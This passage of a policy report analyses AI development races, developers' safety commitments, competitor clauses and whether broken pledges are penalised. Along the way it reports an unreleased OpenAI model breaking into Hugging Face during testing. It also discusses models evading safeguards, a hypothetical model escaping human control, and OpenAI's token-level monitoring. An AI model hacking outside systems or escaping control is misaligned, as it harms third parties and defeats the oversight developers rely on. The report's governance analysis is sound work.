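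Matching a rival's behaviour, the obvious substitute for a formal penalty, doesn't help in a short race for a single prize. In the 2020 paper on incentives, a strategy that begins cautiously and then copies the rival's last move does not increase safety. A rival that races on the first step gets half a step ahead, and a company that copies it from then on never catches up.

Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion about promises to slow down. Three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff period". It begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, each spends half its computing power on this research, and the period lasts 18 months, compared with 69 months at the pace that would be best for them jointly. Gan concludes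 that a voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

Gan's figures imply that a developer that broke such a pledge would at first raise its expected payoff by about 2.7% for each month it saved. An expected penalty above that rate would remove the temptation. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty itself would have to exceed about 5.3% per month saved. These percentages are only illustrative, because the inputs describe a hypothetical scenario and Gan chose one of them so that racing developers spend exactly half their computing power on research.

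The developers in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it throughout, so they cannot respond to a broken promise. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, and the results depend on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. Under a further assumption about how heavily firms discount the future, permanent racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level with safety research, even if they can threaten to retaliate. When the danger is high, the paper's pacing strategy is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

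A promise without a penalty is most useful in that middle range, where racing and restraint would each sustain itself, because it can help firms settle on the better of the two. It cannot make restraint profitable for firms that would rather race, and firms in great danger have reason enough to slow down without it. In the middle range, the threat of a future race takes the place of a penalty. That threat is weaker if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that breaks its promise then has more time to build a lead before its rivals find out.

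Poor information can also spoil the assurance game by turning it into a war of attrition. In the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another well, each firm holds out in the hope that another will give way first.

### Experiments with people

The models assume that companies calculate correctly, or at least copy those that do well. Laboratory experiments can test how people respond to promises and penalties, but most concern environmental agreements, in which participants decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone.

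A refundable deposit is one way to attach a penalty to a promise when no authority can collect fines. Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested such a scheme in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the agreement took effect and the members chose their contributions. Those who complied got their deposits back.

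According to McEvoy's *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, enforcement must be strong enough to deter violations, and members must believe that someone will impose it. A deposit helps with the second requirement because the member has already paid the money. It would also help with the bankrupt company in the race model. At a risk of 50% and with 50% detection, a deposit of just over 0.50 is enough, whereas a fine collected afterward would have to exceed 1.00.

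*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) reports a later experiment in which deposits could increase contributions even when participants were uncertain how much they would benefit. Deposits too small to deter violations also helped. Cherry and McEvoy think these small deposits made it easier for participants to coordinate on cooperating.

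The assurance game may explain why a small deposit could do this. At a risk of 75% and a 50% chance of detection, a company that is certain its rival will race needs a deposit of more than 0.38 to stay cautious. But if each company deposits only 0.10, a company needs to be just 44% confident that its rival will be cautious, down from 60% without a deposit. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same small deposit would usually have no effect.

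Enforcement can also backfire if members have to pay for it. In an experiment by McEvoy (2008), members of an agreement could break their commitments and had to finance the enforcement themselves. Total contributions fell, partly because an agreement needed more members to be worth joining and partly because many members broke their commitments anyway. Average contributions rose significantly when the rules required everybody to join before an agreement could take effect.

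*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports a related experiment in which participants could avoid contributing either by staying out of an agreement or by joining and not complying. Its results suggest that punishing members who break the rules improves compliance only if participation can also be enforced. With both kinds of enforcement, compliance rose considerably.

This seems to contradict Han and colleagues, whose model leaves companies free to decline. The difference probably lies in what happens when a company stays out. In an ordinary environmental agreement, an outsider benefits from everyone else's efforts. In Han and colleagues' race, a refusal cancels the agreement and the other company races too, so the outsider has nothing to exploit. McEvoy's rule that everyone must join works in much the same way. A safety standard lacks this protection if its members stay cautious while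 an outsider races.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* also provides some evidence, from an experiment that simulated an AI race. It recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed it. Participants played in pairs, each as a company choosing in every round between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and a tie split the prize.

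A player who won or tied also risked losing everything if they had made unsafe choices. The risk grew with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It worked rather like an expected penalty, and its size should have affected players' choices. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, the only equilibrium at a 90% maximum is to begin safely and then copy the rival, while at 60% players do better by beginning unsafely.

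Participants in the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% chose unsafe development about equally often, contrary to the prediction the researchers had registered in advance. A player's willingness to take risks in a separate task did not predict unsafe choices either.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the penalty did. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had done so. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and the one they had planned found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the result suggests that people in a race may respond more readily to a rival's last move than to a moderate change in the penalty they face. That would make an early breach particularly damaging, since the other side may respond with its own breach before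 any penalty arrives. The players could not make pledges, and the paper lists commitment, monitoring and liability among the measures to test next.

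## How the promises are worded: thresholds, conditions and clauses about competitors

Outsiders can penalise a developer for breaking a safety promise only if they can distinguish a breach from conduct the promise allows. The wording affects whether they can do this and how much the promise reassures rivals. The parts that matter most for a race are the event that obliges the developer to act and any exception that depends on what competitors do.

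### Promises that cost little until a danger appears

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the if-then commitment with an example about weapons. The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person in the example has a college education and around $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

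Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do both must not release or keep the model. Karnofsky thinks this would probably mean pausing development when tests suggested the tripwire was near.

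People who disagree about the danger can accept the same conditional promise. Those who expect AI to reach the capability threshold soon expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off expect to pay for little more than testing. A company that sees a 10% chance of reaching the threshold will count only a tenth of the cost of the safeguards when it decides whether to sign.

Signing a promise that takes effect only at a threshold does little to reassure rivals, because a company that expects never to have to act on it can sign whether or not it intends to be careful. Rivals get stronger evidence when a model reaches the threshold and the developer has to accept the disadvantages of keeping its promise.

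Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He expects large commercial opportunities to overwhelm voluntary commitments in the long run and thinks regulation will have to back those commitments.

### A threshold that a model has crossed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, a model reaches Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity by showing two main abilities: finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, and planning and carrying out novel attacks, with little or no human involvement. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

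OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing Astra. It made the model less likely to comply with harmful cyber requests, planned to monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards, and limited the first release to a small group. A vice president, Amelia Glaese, said the measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, with a computing overhead of roughly 20%. These measures are better evidence of caution than the original promise because their drawbacks were no longer hypothetical when OpenAI accepted them.

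OpenAI's obligation was once stricter. Under its first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 update removed the medium-risk limit on releases, according to Fortune (2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead refers to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Some experts praised the update's clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that evade safeguards, while others were concerned.

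An if-then commitment also offers no protection if the developer doesn't notice that its condition has been met. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

Even a developer that looks carefully may not be able to tell whether its model has reached a threshold. The most direct test of Karnofsky's tripwire would ask novices to build and release a real weapon with a model's help, which nobody can do. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" in its explanation of a policy rewrite that February.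 Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but that was inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, so that a developer acts when tests suggest that a model is approaching the tripwire. The developer must then decide how large the buffer should be. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced a fixed sixfold buffer with more general requirements in October 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise figure. The new wording may fit the evidence better, but it makes Anthropic's timing harder for a rival to predict.

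Shared standards would need a trigger that works across companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes one that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. The level would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. A developer could therefore pass the agreed level without its rivals knowing.

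### From an emergency exception to a general clause

A threshold determines when a developer must act, and a competitor clause can weaken that obligation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, traces these clauses up to October 2025. The table adds Anthropic's February 2026 change.

| Date | Developer | Condition | What the developer may or must do |
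|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A "clearly bad actor" is likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help stop it | May loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
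| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | May decline to adopt its own protocols |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards, subject to several conditions |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Public models have similar capabilities and weaker security | May adjust its recommended security level |
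| February 2026 | Anthropic | All competitors with highly capable models can show that they contain catastrophic risk | Must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |

Anthropic could hardly have used its 2023 exception for commercial reasons, since another company launching a product faster would not have met the condition. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk, even without bad intentions. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add little risk.

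OpenAI's clause, in a section headed "marginal risk", is more demanding. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to a baseline, such as a world where competitors' models already exist. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer's model is dangerous and poorly protected, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support this.

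Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, had fewer firm commitments to relax because it let the company choose safeguards case by case. In February 2025, the company added a broad clause under which its adoption of the protocols could depend on what the rest of the field did. It removed that clause in September 2025 but kept the option of adjusting security. It also argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. For example, securing one model's weights gives limited protection if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere.

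Williams and colleagues found that, of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six explicitly or implicitly compared the risks of their own models with those of competitors' models. Three of these, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made the comparison when assessing capability or risk. Meta considered a model's risk critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon used a similar test that might include other models.

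The use of a comparison like this can be harder for outsiders to notice than the use of OpenAI's clause. OpenAI must announce that it is relaxing its response to a dangerous model that has crossed a threshold. Under Meta's wording, a competitor's release could mean that the same model never crosses the threshold, so Meta would have no required response to relax.

OpenAI's clause may change. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Constantin. OpenAI had published a separate governance framework that May to meet legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

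OpenAI has since described parts of the new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI hoped this documentation would eventually amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk backed by evidence, and said it was working on a framework for preparing it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the marginal-risk section. If it does, a company could have a thorough argument for its safeguards and still be free to weaken them because of a competitor.

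### What a company must know before it lowers its guard

OpenAI and Anthropic justified their clauses by arguing that stricter safeguards on one model do little good when a similar model is available without them. Williams and colleagues break this argument into three things a company would have to establish:

- The competitor's model has crossed the relevant threshold. Developers struggle to determine this even for their own models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025 while still unsure whether the model required them. A competitor's published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, or use different tests.
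- The competitor's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders may not be able to detect others from a model's behaviour. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.
- Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company needs to decide what counts as a meaningful increase and which safeguards it can relax without causing one.

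How much risk a developer adds by relaxing its safeguards after a competitor has done so depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist might gain nothing from a second poorly protected model, but only if they know about the first, can easily switch to it and would get no more help from using both. A well-known company that relaxed its safeguards could give dangerous help to people who had never heard of the less careful competitor.

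The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, the number of people harmed probably grows with the number who use such models. Williams and colleagues also consider a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could roughly double the chance that at least one escapes, and several escaped models might make one another more dangerous. Other industries seldom allow this reasoning. An airline, for example, would have trouble persuading a regulator to let it cut precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers.

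Safety standards could erode even with perfect information. One careless developer could cause them to fall suddenly, as others relaxed their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Each company could also accept an increase in risk that seemed small on its own, and nobody would notice the total. If six companies in turn each accepted a 10% increase in the total risk, it would rise by 77%.

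OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer offers some protection against a sudden fall in safety standards. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep undercutting each other, but both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that had no such rule. Anthropic's October 2024 clause did not include a similar requirement.

Williams and colleagues examine what the clauses would allow, not cases in which a company used one, so their brief doesn't show how often erosion happens. They also note that companies have reasons to resist erosion. Customers and staff may prefer a safer developer, and a company that removes its protection against a danger it has recognised could find it harder to defend itself in court.

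### The case for an exception

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Karnofsky accepts this concern and suggests that early commitments include "escape clauses" for when a developer not bound by them is close to building more capable models. He thinks partial enforcement could otherwise put responsible companies at a disadvantage in a global race.

An exception can also make the rest of a promise more credible. In the two-company race, a company that stays cautious whatever its rival does can end up with nothing, so the rival may reasonably doubt that the company would keep a promise to do so. The pledge in Han and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it binds a company only if its rival pledges too.

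A clause that states a promise's limits in advance also seems better than a promise that a company quietly abandons. But this defence works best when the conditions are narrow and outsiders can check them. Safeguards take time and money, yet none of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined gives competitive disadvantage as the reason for comparing risks with rivals. The stated test is whether relaxing safeguards would increase the danger to the world. A company under commercial pressure would judge this for itself, with poor information about its rivals and a reason to conclude that the danger would not increase.

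### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

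Anthropic said three problems together made the old policy hard to sustain. Ambiguous test results weakened the public case that its models were dangerous. American politics had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. And the policy's higher levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. As an example, Anthropic cited the highest security standard for model weights set out by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the standard as "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

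Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also reported that the old policy had partly worked. The need to comply had led it to develop better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it had introduced them without an unreasonable burden. So the experience up to 2026 did not show that a promise to act alone was too burdensome to keep. Anthropic was preparing for burdens that it expected at higher levels of capability.

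The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. A clause from October 2024 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a competitor, although the company describes its previous policy as making promises regardless of what others did.

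The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic itself plans to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models for signs of bad behaviour, and explore unusual ways of improving security. It recommends much more for the industry. Every developer should be able to argue strongly that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal a model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Security should also stop the company's own staff, including its chief executive, from getting around the rules on use. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

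The policy also moves from lists of required controls towards "strong arguments" that risks are low. Anthropic found detailed lists too rigid for models that do not exist yet. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, which makes it harder to tell whether two companies are equally careful.

Many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

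### Matching restraint and matching laxity

Version 3.4 also contains promises that depend on competitors being careful, the reverse of the usual competitor clause. They apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress at least doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure of effective computing power, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in the same period.

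METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier resembles this threshold, but it covered only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's definition concerns overall capabilities and uses a longer period of comparison. Anthropic specified in July that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

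Once a model is highly capable, Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk and delay until it can.

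Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and that it could copy at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

A promise to match restraint gives a rival a reason to be careful. Suppose each company in the two-company race could immediately see what the other was doing and would certainly copy it. At a 50% risk of disaster, a company's expected value would then be 0.50 if it was cautious and 0.38 if it raced. Caution would therefore be the better choice, even if the race would be a prisoner's dilemma without the copying.

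Letting a developer relax its standards when a rival does provides only part of this incentive. A careless rival may lose its advantage, but a careful one has no assurance of getting anything in return. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 combined this kind of permission with a general promise to be careful, so on paper it was close to a matching strategy. Because that promise was already largely conditional, the 2026 change mainly affected what happens when nobody knows enough about the competitors.

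Under the old wording, Anthropic stayed bound unless it could point to a competitor without equivalent safeguards. The new wording requires it to match its competitors' caution only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Anthropic expects to lack the necessary information in many cases, and it is now free to proceed when that happens, at least if it has no clear lead. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that the company may also pause in other circumstances, but a rival cannot rely on that as it could on an obligation.

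Anthropic's obligation to delay when it is ahead does not require evidence that competitors are careful. The obligation lasts only as long as the lead, however, and leads among American developers are rarely more than a few months. Anthropic could use part of such a lead to work on safety, but it would be free to end the delay once a competitor came close, even if the safeguards were unfinished.

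If two developers each promised to match the other's restraint, both could wait for strong evidence of the other's caution, and neither would have to delay in the meantime. To end the wait, one would have to show its safeguards first, without assurance that the other would follow.

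## Whether developers keep their promises, and what breaking them costs

A developer deciding whether to believe a rival's promise can look at whether companies kept earlier ones. The first large set of joint promises was the eight commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

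### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

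The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Some of those ten do little model development, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applies to them.

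A company could score zero in this study either because it did not do something or because it did not disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did, so the average score is not the share of promises they kept. The last column of the table gives the likelier explanation for each promise, inferred from what the promise involves.

| Promise | Result | Likelier meaning of a zero |
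|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Average 17%; eleven companies at zero | Often not disclosed, since details could help a thief |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average 34%; eight companies at zero | Often not done, since a reward works only if people know about it |
| Share information with government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point | Unclear, since a company may not be free to disclose it |
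| Report a model's limitations | OpenAI was among those without the point | Probably not done, since the promise was to publish |

The paper gives the average score for model weights as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but the individual scores it reports average 17%.

Some scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave points for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

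The study also can't show whether the commitments changed how companies behave. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, for example, but companies might have done this anyway because it helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists the actions it took on each commitment. Anthropic (2025) maintains an overview of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, though this is the company's own account.

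### The Seoul deadline

The main promise of the 2024 Seoul commitments is easier to check, because it was to publish a document by a deadline. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, including the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable.

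Four companies later joined the original sixteen signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government was still adding names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, so some of the late joiners may have had little time to meet the commitments.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from around the time of the deadline, includes frameworks from eleven of the twenty companies, counting a draft from xAI. Seven companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR's other page gives the number of published policies as twelve.

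In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework and Mistral had not published a full one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Either company may follow a framework internally, but that would not fulfill a promise to publish one.

The signatories' promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits matters more in a race than the requirement to publish, but it is much harder to score. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a risk threshold to a decision about release. xAI could therefore meet the requirement to publish without committing itself to much.

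### The ratings of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, published its latest AI safety index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the institute's summary, the best grade for safety frameworks was a B-. The best grade for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very capable systems, was a D+.

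These grades reflect how good the reviewers judge a company's practices to be, so a company that promised little and kept its promises could still fail. The grades also depend partly on disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and all three failing companies are among those four. Axios also notes that several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their model weights for others to adapt.

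The index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. All four were among the six best performers on the White House commitments. A compliance score can miss such changes because a company that rewrites a promise before having to act on it isn't counted as breaking it.

### What followed four broken or withdrawn promises

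In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this work had never received anything close to that share, according to people familiar with it. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and within weeks he joined Anthropic. The pledge set no yearly amounts, so an outsider could not have proved a breach before 2027, and the reports of the shortfall came from people inside the company.

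In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report, although it had promised the White House it would publish one for each significant new model. Google called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of also breaking its Seoul commitments. The known consequences were the letter and some bad press.

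xAI published its draft framework on the day the Paris summit opened, 10 February 2025. The draft applied to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would have a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the new deadline had passed, and the final version appeared in August. xAI's owner, SpaceX, then raised $75 billion in its share offering of June 2026. That is weak evidence about how investors regard late safety frameworks, because they were also buying a rocket company. But the delay clearly did not keep xAI's owner from raising money.

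In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. This case is harder to classify because the company announced and explained the change, and its policy had always allowed amendments, but people who had relied on the promise still lost it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described such changes across the industry as moving the goalposts. The institute still ranked Anthropic first, but advised it to reverse this change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

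Breaking a promise may also make a company's later promises less credible. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers Amodei sincere but expects Anthropic to revise his pacing proposals if they get in its way. If rivals expect the same, the proposals do little to reassure them.

### Staff

Staff have the most obvious power to punish a developer for breaking a promise, since they are hard to replace and often know about it first. Amodei makes the strongest claim for their influence. He says that when recruits cite a practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic, rivals "almost without fail" take more interest in it. But this is his testimony about his own company, and he does not name the practices or the companies that changed.

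thezvi suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the rival a false idea of its importance. The rival might still adopt the practice, so the pressure could work even if the reason was insincere. But Amodei describes a reward for good practice. A penalty for broken promises requires people to leave, or to refuse an offer, because of the breach.

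Leike's departure from OpenAI is the closest example of a developer losing a senior researcher over a broken promise. He gave neglect of safety as a reason for leaving and went to a direct competitor. But OpenAI had been in turmoil since its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman six months earlier, so the computing pledge was probably only part of why he left.

A researcher unhappy with Anthropic's change of policy would have achieved little by moving to another large developer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own promises too, and Anthropic still had the best safety rating in the industry. Shares also give staff a reason to stay. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most holders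 had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

### Customers and public buyers

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it dropped its promise, to $16.96 billion in the third, more than three and a half times as much. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the third-quarter figure and puts the second quarter at $11.56 billion. The first-quarter figure is the difference between that and the $16.29 billion that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports for the first half of the year. In the twelve months to September, the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the previous year grew from just over 950 to more than 11,900.

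These figures are fairly good evidence that there was no customer revolt large enough to stop the company growing, because most customers pay according to use and could have cut their spending quickly. Anthropic may still have lost some business, since nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown with the promise in place. The figures also don't show whether customers approved of the change or had even heard of it. Much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work, and a buyer who cared about safety would have struggled to find a supplier with a better rating.

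Growth slowed from well over 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes this mainly to models that customers liked less and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. If he is right, customers reacted within months to a decline in relative quality, and any reaction to the dropped promise was too small to find in the accounts.

In the clearest case of a public buyer imposing a penalty, the Pentagon punished a developer for keeping restrictions in place. It barred Anthropic as a supplier and labelled it a national security risk after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Those restrictions are not part of the promise to pause, but the case shows the risk of relying on governments as customers to enforce safety standards, since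 a government may want fewer restrictions than the developer has promised to keep.

### Investors, press and ratings

Nine months after the policy change, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed the first day 17% higher, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors may have thought the promise unimportant or been relieved that it was gone, but we can't tell which from the price.

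Investors have a reason to worry about accidents. Trevor Noren, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), said the immediate question was what misbehaving models meant for the company's ability to grow. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even a rival's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Such damage is a poor penalty for carelessness because it would hurt careful companies too and leave much of the advantage of cutting corners in place.

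A company's own reputation is a more useful deterrent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's filing lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business, so the company at least considers it worth protecting. But shareholders who lost faith in him could do little except sell, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

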